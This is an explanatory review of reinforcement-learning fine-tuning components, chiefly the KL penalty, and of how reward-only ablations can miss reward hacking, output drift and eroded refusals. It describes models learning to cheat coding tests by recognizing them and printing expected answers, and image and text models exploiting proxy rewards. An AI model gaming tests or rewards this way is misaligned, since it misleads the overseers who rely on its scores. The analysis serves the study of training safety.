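# What reward-only ablations miss about the safety role of training components

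## Training components and what an ablation measures

Many AI models are fine-tuned with reinforcement learning late in training, after they have learned to write text or draw images from many examples. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers use this method to make chat models follow instructions and to improve them at mathematics and programming.

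The algorithms have parts besides the score. One penalizes drift from the starting model, another limits how much a single update can gain, and a third rescales the scores. Some algorithms also train a second network to predict the scores. To find out whether a part is worth including, researchers run an ablation, in which they train two versions, called arms, one with the part and one without it. They usually compare the arms on reward, benchmark accuracy, or win rate, which is how often a judge prefers one arm's outputs to the other's.

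If the arms tie, that suggests the part is useless only for the quantities measured. The part may still have limited reward hacking (raising the score in ways the designers did not intend), distribution drift (changes in the model's outputs, including on prompts unrelated to the training task), or the loss of refusals to harmful requests. Evidence for such effects is strong for the drift penalty in image generation, mixed for language models, and close to absent for the score-predicting network.

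### The fine-tuning loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write it as π_θ(y | x), the probability that a model with parameters θ produces output y for prompt x. In each round of training, the policy samples one or more outputs for each prompt in a batch, and a scorer gives every output a number, the reward. The scorer may be a reward model, which is a network trained on human comparisons between outputs. It may also be a rule, such as a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem, or another language model instructed to act as a judge. Training with rule-based rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) call all of these proxy rewards, since each approximates a true reward that the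 trainer cannot access. Some experiments add a gold reward, a more trusted score that is not used in training.

The last step is the update. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the goal of maximizing expected reward, J(θ) = E[R], and shows that its gradient is the average of R times the gradient of log π_θ. In practice, the optimizer raises the log-probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward, which is very noisy. If every output to an easy prompt scores about 1, the optimizer pushes all of them up, even though only the differences between them carry information. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt, and weight each output by the remainder, called the advantage. This reduces noise without changing the average gradient, as long as the baseline does not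 depend on the chosen output, because the gradient of log π_θ averages to zero over the policy's own samples.

### The objectives

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, for years the standard algorithm for this work. A trainer would like to take several optimization steps on each batch of samples, since sampling is expensive, but doing so naively often produces destructively large changes. PPO maximizes a clipped objective:

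L(θ) = E[ min( ρ_t · A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t ) ], with ρ_t = π_θ(o_t | s_t) / π_old(o_t | s_t)

Here o_t is the token (a word or word fragment) at position t, and s_t is the prompt together with the tokens before it. π_old is the policy that produced the samples, A_t is the estimated advantage of the token, and E is the average over the batch. The ratio ρ_t equals 1 before the first step and changes as the new policy departs from the old one. The clip function keeps it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. At that value, when a token has a positive advantage, the objective stops improving once the token's probability has risen by 20%. When the advantage is negative, the same happens after a 20% fall. The minimum makes the objective a pessimistic estimate, because clipping can remove gains from large changes in the ratio but not losses.

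PPO also trains a value model V(s), or critic, which predicts future reward from the text so far. PPO uses these predictions to compute δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where r_t is the reward at step t and γ discounts later rewards. δ_t measures how much better step t turned out than the value model had predicted. The advantage is a weighted sum of the δ terms from step t onward. The term l steps ahead has weight (γλ)^l, and λ sets how much the estimate relies on the value model rather than on observed rewards.

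The KL penalty involves a different comparison. Its objective is

J_β(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), with KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The second average runs over outputs sampled from the policy in training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference rarely gives. The coefficient β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

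Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse, partly because Schulman and colleagues also tested a "KL penalty". Theirs measured the distance from π_old, the policy of the previous round. This kind of limit resets every round, so a policy can move any distance in small steps. Only the penalty toward a frozen reference measures the total distance from where the policy started.

GRPO came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of G outputs for each question, scores them r_1 to r_G, and dispenses with the value model by using the group's own average as the baseline:

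A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Every token of output i receives the advantage A_i. If one of four outputs is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct output an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The division is called advantage normalization. GRPO then averages the clipped objective over the tokens of each output and over the group, and subtracts β times an estimate of the KL divergence. This differs in an important way from PPO implementations for language models, which usually subtract the KL term from each token's reward.

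### What each component might be protecting

| Component | Usual engineering purpose | Safety role it could have |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Keeps outputs in the region where the reward model is accurate; preserves fluency and general skills | Holds back a shift toward rare exploits; preserves refusals learned earlier |
| Clipping | Prevents destructive updates when the trainer reuses samples | Slows the growth of a rare output that happens to score well |
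| Advantage normalization | Puts questions with different spreads of reward on one scale | Sets how much a rare success counts, which may help or harm |
| Value model | Reduces noise and assigns credit to individual tokens | Could change which steps of an exploit gain reinforcement |

The entries in the right-hand column are hypotheses, and they are not equally plausible.

One stated purpose of the KL penalty is to limit exploitation of an imperfect reward model. *DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty as the standard remedy for over-optimization, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) says it also mitigates language drift and catastrophic forgetting. However, the trainer computes the penalty on training prompts. In a run on maths problems, the penalty therefore limits drift on maths problems, and it protects the model's refusals only indirectly, to the extent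 that limiting this drift also limits changes to the parameters that both behaviours share.

Clipping may have a safety role in slowing the growth of rare behaviors, including ways of cheating on tests. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, gave an example for a different purpose that shows how. With ε = 0.2, a token of probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, whereas a token of probability 0.9 has a nominal ceiling of 1.08, which is no limit in practice. The upper clip therefore mainly restricts rare tokens. Yu and colleagues saw this as a hindrance to exploration and raised the upper limit to 0.28, a change they named Clip-Higher. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) says the looser limit helps in programming because it permits a large update to reinforce a rare successful output,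 such as a bug fix that passes all the tests. But code that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers passes them too. If each round moved a token exactly to its limit, growth from 1% to 50% would take 22 rounds at a factor of 1.2 and 16 rounds at 1.28. Clipping would therefore delay the spread of such cheating without preventing it, and would delay legitimate solutions just as much.

It is unclear whether removing advantage normalization should make training more or less safe. The practitioner guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on very easy and very hard prompts, where nearly all outputs in a group get the same score. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact form for pass-or-fail rewards: with large groups, GRPO in effect maximizes 2·arcsin(√p) rather than p, the pass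 rate. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 10 at p = 0.01 and 2 at p = 0.5. An extra percentage point of passes therefore counts five times as much on a question the model almost never solves as on one it solves half the time. If the rare passes on such hard questions are hacks, normalization amplifies them, and removing it should make training safer.

In theory, the value model has the weakest claim to a safety role. An ideal baseline does not change the average gradient, so removing it should not change what the policy learns on average. But a real value model is approximate, and its errors bias the gradient once the advantage relies on its predictions. Any effect on safety would have to come from those errors, from finer credit assignment or from lower noise, which could make the policy more or less safe.

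### How components come to be dropped

*DeepSeekMath* removed the value model to save memory and computation and to avoid a difficult training problem. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train for text because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, while the value model has to be accurate at every token. The paper reported scores on maths benchmarks alongside the change, including 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). It kept the KL term, with β = 0.04.

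A year later Yu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty. They argue briefly that training from human feedback aims to align the model while keeping it close to where it started, but a model that learns long chains of reasoning moves far from that point anyway, so the restriction "is not necessary". This is a good reason to expect a strong penalty to obstruct learning, but not a reason to think the drift is harmless. The paper includes no ablation of the KL term that could test either point.

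The paper reports a step-by-step table for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition. Plain GRPO scores 30, and five successive changes raise the score to 36, 38, 41, 42 and 50, compared with 47 for DeepSeek's comparable model. During training, Yu and colleagues also monitored response length, reward, entropy (how spread out the policy's choices are) and the average probability of the generated tokens. They noticed that the final reward on training questions often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out ones, so reward was an unreliable guide even to the mathematical ability it was meant to track.

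Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) published Dr. GRPO in the same month, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which weights questions unequally, and its division by response length, which penalises long wrong answers less than short ones. They justified the removals with a derivation and tested them on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, comparing GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training reward, response length and accuracy on five maths benchmarks. Dr. GRPO maintained performance while making incorrect answers much shorter. A separate 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 43.3% on AIME 2024.

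Liu, Chen and colleagues treated the KL term differently in that paper, setting β = 0 throughout as a starting assumption. They reason that the penalty exists to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, so it is unnecessary with a rule-based checker, which is accurate everywhere. They add that dropping the term saves memory and may improve results. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists the KL divergence as one of three "sources of bias" that Dr. GRPO removes, but Liu, Chen and colleagues had argued bias only for the other two. This is a small slip, but it is one way a working assumption becomes accepted opinion about what a component does.

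Training recipes have since differed on whether to keep the KL penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it "to encourage exploration" and rewards correctness alone. The test-and-repair recipe for code trains with DAPO, whose objective also has no KL term. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards. But the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) keeps the term in its version of GRPO, for a general-purpose model that also has to satisfy human preferences. ProRL, a recipe for long reasoning runs, also keeps it but periodically replaces the reference policy with a newer one. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites ProRL as evidence that the term still prevents overfitting and keeps long runs stable.

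Some papers do warn about dropping the penalty. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that without it a policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant outputs. Ackermann and colleagues warn more specifically that dropping it risks reward hacking when the scorer is a reward model or a language-model judge.

The disagreement is about whether a rule-based reward is accurate everywhere. The claim is at least reasonable for DAPO's own data, because DAPO rewrote its 17,000 maths problems so that every answer is an integer, and a program compares integers without error. Even there, the program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning that led to it. In programming, the rule is a set of tests, which cover only the cases their writers thought of. The argument for β = 0 was made for maths, but β = 0 is now used for programming too.

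### Why equal reward leaves safety open

Expected reward depends only on the probability a policy assigns to outputs with each score. Two policies that solve the same share of problems therefore have equal expected reward, even if they reach the solutions in different ways. The KL penalty also depends on how they reach them, and the optimum of the penalized objective shows how.

Fix one prompt and treat the probabilities π(y) as free numbers that sum to 1. The task is to maximize

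Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation in full. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint (unrelated to the λ in PPO's advantage) and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

R(y) − β( log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for all outputs. Exponentiate, and the constant becomes the factor that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

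π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( R(y)/β )

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each output reweighted by an exponential function of its reward. Because the objective is strictly concave when β > 0, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes, this optimum is the only one. Dividing the formula for one output a by the formula for another output b gives the property that matters here:

π*(a) / π*(b) = ( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) · exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β )

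If a and b earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their ratio stays where the reference had it.

Suppose a coding model faces a problem whose tests a program can cheat. 30% of the time, the reference policy writes an honest solution that passes, 1% of the time it writes a hack that passes, and 69% of the time it writes a program that fails. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. We can compute the optimal policy directly for several values of β and compare it with two policies that are equally good solutions to the problem without the penalty.

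| Policy | Honest pass | Hack | Failure | Expected reward | Hacks among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 1% | 69% | 0.31 | 3.2% |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 53.2% | 1.8% | 45.0% | 0.55 | 3.2% |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 74.4% | 2.5% | 23.1% | 0.77 | 3.2% |
| Optimum, β = 0.2 | 95.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.985 | 3.2% |
| No penalty, all honest | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0% |
| No penalty, all hack | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 100% |

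Hacks make up 1/31 of passing outputs at every positive β. Weakening the penalty turns failures into passes but doesn't change the mix of passes. At β = 0, nothing constrains that mix, and every policy that always passes is optimal, including one that produces only hacks. An ablation scored by reward would score the last two rows equally and rank both above every penalized arm.

The two policies do score differently under the penalized objective. Moving all probability onto the honest solution gives a KL divergence of log(1/0.30) = 1.2, and moving it all onto the hack gives log(1/0.01) = 4.6. With β = 0.2, the honest policy scores 0.76 and the hacking policy scores 0.08. A trainer who had dropped the penalty but still logged the divergence would see the same gap in divergence.

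Even with the penalty, the absolute frequency of hacks in the table rises from 1% to 3.2%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized optimum gives nonzero probability to every output that the reference could produce. The proof is meant to show that the policy keeps its diversity, but it applies equally to unwanted outputs.

### Limits of the example

Removing the KL penalty removes a guarantee about where training ends, but it does not push the policy toward hacks. The simplest possible learner has one adjustable number for each of the three kinds of output and uses exact gradients. Each number rises at a rate equal to that kind's current probability times the margin by which its reward beats the average. At the start, that rate is 0.30 × 0.69 = 0.207 for honest solutions and 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007 for hacks. Honest solutions therefore gain faster, and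 the unpenalized learner ends with a smaller share of hacks than the penalized optimum would have. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such collapse onto a few outcomes to the expected-reward objective itself, and describes the KL term as only a counterweight that needs careful tuning. Which outcome comes to dominate depends on the starting probabilities and on luck in sampling. In a real network it presumably also depends on how well a trick carries over from one prompt to the next, which this toy learner cannot represent. Either no hacking or a lot of it would therefore be unsurprising in a run without the penalty.

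Real runs also stop after a limited number of steps, before reaching the optimum, and many do not follow the gradient of their stated objective. Shah and colleagues show that placing the KL estimate directly in the loss, as GRPO does, gives a biased gradient, so training optimizes something other than the penalized reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues work out the effect of this bias. Under the correct gradient, the force that pulls an output back toward its reference probability is log(π_θ/π_ref), which keeps growing as the output becomes more common. GRPO's force is 1 − π_ref/π_θ, which can never exceed 1. For a hack that has risen from 1% to 50%, the correct force is 3.9 and GRPO's is 0.98. GRPO's penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the correct one, when a hack has become common. If someone removes this term from GRPO and sees no change in hacking, the result applies only to this weak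 version of the penalty.

The last limit is the most serious, because it applies even at the exact optimum. The 1/31 result assumes that the policy can raise the probability of honest programs that pass while lowering that of honest programs that fail. On a hard problem, the policy may be unable to tell in advance which honest programs will pass, so it can only choose between attempting the problem honestly and cheating. In the example, the reference attempts the problem honestly 99% of the time and succeeds in 30 of those 99 cases, while cheating always works. The same exponential formula now applies to the average rewards of the two approaches, which are no longer equal, at 0.30 for honest attempts and 1.0 for cheating. The optimal policy cheats 2% of the time at β = 1, 25% at β = 0.2, and 91% at β = 0.1.

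Changing the form of the penalty does not solve this problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses a forward KL penalty, which averages over the reference policy's outputs instead of the trained policy's. It finds that the strategy with the highest reward still gets nearly all the probability once its lead in reward is large relative to β. With the numbers above, β = 0.03 is low enough to give cheating at least 95% of the probability. Cheating has the largest lead on problems the model can rarely solve honestly, so a penalty of fixed strength protects least on the hardest training problems.

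## Removing the KL penalty in image generation

The clearest documented case of a component that looks useless when judged by the training score comes from image generation. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) adapted GRPO to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open text-to-image model, and trained it on three tasks with and without the KL penalty. Removing the penalty changed the images but barely affected the scores on the training tasks.

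### How Flow-GRPO works

Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a flow-matching model. It starts from pure noise at time t = 1 and moves in small steps to a finished picture at t = 0. At each step a network predicts a velocity v, the direction and rate at which the values that make up the image should change. Normally this path is deterministic, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same picture.

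Reinforcement learning needs varied outputs to compare. Flow-GRPO therefore adds noise at every step and corrects the velocity so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. Each step is then a random draw from a normal distribution, which can be treated much like a token in a language model. The rest of the method is ordinary GRPO, with the policy generating 24 images per prompt in 10 steps each.

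The KL penalty is easy to compute in this setting. At each step, the trained model and the reference model define two normal distributions with the same spread and different means, so the divergence reduces to a weighted squared distance between their velocities:

KL_t = w(t) · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖², with w(t) = (Δt/2) · ( σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t )²

Here σ_t sets how much noise the sampler adds and Δt is the length of the step.

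### The tasks and the results

The first task, composition, was to draw the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. The reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that runs an object detector on the picture and applies fixed rules to what it finds. For counting prompts the reward is 1 − |N_gen − N_ref|/N_ref, so a picture of three giraffes earns 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. The second task was to draw a sign with a given text, and the reward fell with the number of character edits needed to correct the text. The third was to produce images people prefer, as estimated by PickScore, a model trained on human choices between pairs of images.

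Liu and colleagues checked for damage by generating pictures for DrawBench, a separate benchmark of varied prompts, and scoring them with four automatic metrics. Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive a picture is. DeQA detects distortion, texture damage and similar low-level faults. ImageReward and UnifiedReward estimate human preference.

| Task and arm | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
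|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 / 0.59 / 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| Composition, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| Composition, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| Preference, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
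| Preference, with penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

The runs with and without the KL penalty both score 0.95 on composition. Without the penalty, DeQA falls from 4.07 to 2.77 and ImageReward drops by half, whereas with it DeQA hardly changes and ImageReward improves. The pattern is milder in text rendering, where the run without the penalty is one point ahead on accuracy but worse on all four quality metrics. Judged by task score alone, the penalty would have seemed useless for composition and slightly harmful for text.

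The table gives one number per arm and no measure of variation across repeated training runs, so a gap like 0.93 against 0.92 means little. The DeQA gap of 1.24 on composition is much harder to attribute to chance, and the arm with the penalty does better in all eight quality comparisons on these two tasks.

The composition result is also relevant to the claim by Liu, Chen and colleagues that an accurate rule-based checker makes the penalty unnecessary. GenEval is about as close to a rule-based checker as image generation gets, although its rules rely on a learned detector. Even if it counted giraffes perfectly, it would still give full marks to an ugly image with the right number of them. An accurate checker is not enough when the trainer also cares about qualities it doesn't measure.

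Image quality and diversity are only stand-ins for safety here. None of the ablations in this section tested whether a model became more willing to draw something it should decline to draw. ImageReward comes closest, since Liu and colleagues describe it as capturing harmlessness along with visual fidelity and fit to the prompt, but one blended score on ordinary prompts cannot isolate a change in harmlessness. Image quality is analogous to refusals in a chat model trained on maths problems, because both are properties of the reference model that the reward does not check. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether refusals also erode.

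### When the evaluation resembles the reward

Judged by the same four metrics, removing the KL penalty appears harmless on the preference task. The model trained without it scores higher on Aesthetic Score and slightly lower on the other three metrics, and both trained models score well above the starting model on all four.

The pictures had collapsed into a single style. Different random seeds, which should give different pictures for the same prompt, gave nearly identical ones, while the arm with the penalty kept its variety.

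Liu and colleagues suggest that the metrics missed quality damage on this task because they overlap with the reward. This is plausible, since ImageReward, like PickScore, was trained to predict human preferences, and Aesthetic Score, like PickScore, is built on CLIP, a network that matches images to text. If training produces a look that PickScore overrates, the other two metrics will probably overrate it too, so evaluating with them is close to scoring the model on the training reward again.

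Overlap only partly explains why the metrics missed the collapse. All four score one picture at a time, and the reported figure is an average, so a model that draws the same excellent picture a hundred times gets an excellent average. Even a metric unrelated to PickScore would have missed the collapse if it scored pictures individually. Detecting a loss of diversity requires comparing several outputs for the same prompt.

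The metrics have a further weakness that matters even for single pictures. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained another image model on several common rewards and found structural faults under all of them, such as duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. They assembled 202 pairs, each with one clean and one faulty image, and checked which image each scorer rated higher. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

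| Scorer | Accuracy at preferring the clean image |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 0.51 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 |

These are the four metrics in the Flow-GRPO table, so steady scores on them are weak evidence that the objects in the pictures are still properly formed. The drop in DeQA on composition is still informative, because DeQA targets distortion and texture damage, but there may also have been structural damage that it missed.

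### The cost of the penalty

Liu and colleagues report that training with the KL penalty can reach the same reward as training without it, but takes longer. They argue from the learning curves that the penalty does more than stop training early. *GARDO* (2025) similarly objects that a KL penalty slows training, and adds that it limits exploration.

The penalty's strength, β, also needed tuning. Liu and colleagues chose it to keep the divergence small and nearly constant during training, using 0.04 for the composition and text tasks and 0.01 for the preference task. Their results are for a well-chosen β, and an arbitrary one could easily do worse on either score or quality. Even with this tuning, reward hacking remained on certain prompts.

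### Whether the result generalizes

Several later papers removed the penalty from other image models, but not all of them are independent of the original paper, *Flow-GRPO*. *UniGRPO* has the same first author, and *AR-GRPO*, like *Flow-GRPO*, included researchers from the technology company Kuaishou.

*AR-GRPO* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the diversity measurements missing from the Flow-GRPO table. It trained LlamaGen, a model that builds a picture token by token, as a language model builds text. The task was to draw the object categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the reward combined fit to the category, image quality and realism. The evaluation compared whole sets of generated pictures with real ones. Precision measures how many generated pictures fall within the range of real photographs, and recall measures how much of that range the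 model can produce. Inception Score is high when a classifier recognizes the pictures confidently and they span many categories. FID measures the distance between the generated and real distributions, so lower is better.

| Arm | Inception Score | Precision | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 193.61 | 0.84 | 5.46 | 0.46 |
| No penalty | 220.57 | 0.88 | 7.83 | 0.32 |
| With penalty | 211.67 | 0.86 | 5.91 | 0.40 |

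Removing the KL penalty improved Inception Score and precision but worsened FID and recall. The model trained without it produced more recognizable but less varied images. The penalty prevented most of the rise in FID and a little over half of the loss of recall, so it slowed the decline in variety but did not stop it. It also did not stop reward hacking. Even with the penalty, reward kept rising late in training while the model's performance got worse, and Yuan and colleagues evaluated early checkpoints, taken after 100 steps for this task.

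Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report a milder result in *dFlowGRPO*. They trained FUDOKI, a model that refines all the tokens of an image over several steps, on the GenEval reward without a KL penalty (β = 0) and with one (β = 0.01). Both runs reached 0.93 after 3,300 steps with similar learning curves, and the penalized run did better on most of the other scores on DrawBench. Both findings match the Flow-GRPO result. But the unpenalized run also beat the starting model on five of those scores and lost only a little on Aesthetic Score, so removing the penalty reduced the gains and did little visible damage.

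The starting point may explain part of the difference. Wan and colleagues ran FUDOKI without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that strengthens the prompt's influence during generation. FUDOKI scores about 0.61 on GenEval without guidance and 0.77 with it, so the starting model was performing below its ability and was easier to improve. The other scores again measured quality and preference, which would not reveal a collapse in diversity.

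The penalty added little training time in this experiment. The first 100 updates took 2.02 hours with it and 1.91 without, and it did not noticeably slow learning. The extra training time in Flow-GRPO is therefore not inevitable. Wan and colleagues checked that their main scores held up across three random seeds at evaluation, but they lacked the resources to repeat the training, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between the experimental arms is chance.

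### When a KL penalty is not enough

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *UniGRPO*, report a case where the standard KL penalty failed. They trained Bagel, a model that writes out its reasoning about a prompt before drawing the picture, and compared no constraint on the image part with two penalties meant to keep it near its reference. With no constraint, the reward on held-out prompts rose and then fell, and the pictures took on unnatural, oversaturated textures. With the KL penalty, the training reward dropped a lot, which suggests that the penalty was already strong, yet grid-like artifacts still appeared by step 250 and ended the run. An unweighted squared penalty on the difference in velocity, ‖v_θ − v_ref‖², gave stable training and realistic textures.

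Their explanation concerns the weight w(t). Flow-GRPO sets σ_t = 0.7·√(t/(1 − t)). With that value, both terms inside the bracket of w(t) become multiples of √((1 − t)/t), and the weight simplifies to

w(t) ≈ 1.58 · Δt · (1 − t)/t

For steps of equal length, the factor (1 − t)/t is 0.11 at t = 0.9, near the start of generation, when the picture is mostly noise, and 9 at t = 0.1, near the end. The same departure from the reference velocity is therefore penalized 81 times more heavily at the later step. Liu, Ye and colleagues argue that the optimizer exploits the steps where the penalty is weak, and that a uniform penalty leaves fewer of them.

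The arithmetic is right, but the ablation does not isolate this cause. The two penalties may also have differed in overall strength, and the only evidence is reward curves and sample pictures. Grid patterns also look like fine detail, which forms late in generation, where the weighted penalty is strongest. The experiment does show that an arm "with KL" can hack the reward about as visibly as an arm without it. If the comparison had stopped at two arms, readers would naturally but wrongly have concluded that staying close to the reference does not help.

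Papers do not use the term "KL regularization" consistently. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) implement it as a squared distance between velocities. They say this matches Flow-GRPO, but Flow-GRPO's published formula also weights that distance.

### Drift caused by the optimizer

McAllister and colleagues also propose an explanation for the damage. Flow-GRPO reinforces the random noise along the generation path of any image that scored above average. They argue that only a small part of that noise affected the score, and that reinforcing the rest moves the model in directions that don't affect the reward. This would be distribution drift more than reward hacking, since the changes do not raise the reward. The explanation fits the composition result, where image quality fell but the final score was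 no higher.

One study compared Flow-GRPO with a different update rule, which makes two slightly different pictures from the same starting noise and moves the model in the direction from the worse picture to the better one. Both methods trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for up to 1,000 rounds. The main experiments left the KL penalty off because it could mask differences between the algorithms. After about 500 rounds, Flow-GRPO began to produce grid patterns and abrupt changes of style. Strong horizontal stripes covered almost every picture at round 830 but had gone by round 835, so an ablation that evaluated only the later checkpoint would have missed them.

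The new method never produced the grids, but it oversaturated colours when training ran long, and at equal reward it lost diversity about as fast as Flow-GRPO. The noisy updates are therefore a likely cause of the grids, whereas the loss of diversity seems to come from optimizing these rewards at all. How protective a KL penalty appears will depend on the training algorithm, because a less noisy algorithm causes less damage for the penalty to prevent.

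When McAllister and colleagues restored the penalty at Flow-GRPO's default of β = 0.04, both algorithms kept more diversity but lost some prompt alignment and estimated human preference. The size of these losses depended strongly on β. This result is less favorable to the penalty than the tie in Flow-GRPO, because here the penalty visibly reduced qualities the trainer wanted.

Two further papers differ on whether the KL penalty is worth the trade-off. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) added an adaptive KL penalty to the DiffusionNFT algorithm and found fewer of the blank white backgrounds associated with reward hacking, while reward stayed high. *iADD* (2026) compared methods on diversity at a fixed reward and on reward at a fixed diversity, so that no method could look good just because it had trained less. Its KL-regularized variant was more robust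 to hacking but did not match the paper's own method, which has no KL term.

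## The KL penalty against learned reward models in text

The usual argument for the KL penalty in language models is that it keeps the policy's outputs close to the starting policy's, on which developers trained the reward model and where its scores are most accurate. Experiments only partly support this. In the best-known experiment, the penalty achieved no more than stopping the run early would have. In later experiments it achieved more, but other restraints on the policy often worked better.

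### The gold-reward experiment

Researchers need to know the true quality of many outputs to see when a policy starts exploiting a reward model, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then used PPO to train GPT-3 policies against a proxy, recording both the proxy and gold scores during training.

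The proxy score kept climbing as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

G(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a reflects the early gains and b how quickly exploitation reduces them. The gold score peaks where its derivative, a − b · log d − b, is zero, which is at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxy models had about the same a and a smaller b, so the peak came at a larger d. Policy size mattered much less. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

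The paper also tested a simpler optimization method, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the top answer among 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer among 100 samples was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

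None of the runs described so far used a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied its strength in a further set of runs, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Stronger penalties made the policy's drift level off sooner, and the gold score levelled off with it. At any given KL divergence, the penalty left the gold score unchanged but raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between them. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in all other runs, but warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

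### The early-stopping objection

If the gold score depends only on KL distance, a penalized run that settles at a given distance ends with the same gold score an unpenalized run had at that distance. The penalty then only determines where the run stops, and a trainer could do the same by saving checkpoints from an unpenalized run and picking one. Ackermann and colleagues cite this result as one reason recent teams have dropped the penalty.

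The result is less surprising given that the penalized optimum has the highest proxy reward of all policies at the same distance from the reference. The penalty limits how far the policy drifts, but the policy still uses that drift to raise the proxy reward, and nothing in the objective refers to the gold score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that maximizing a wrong objective over a smaller set of policies is still maximizing the wrong objective.

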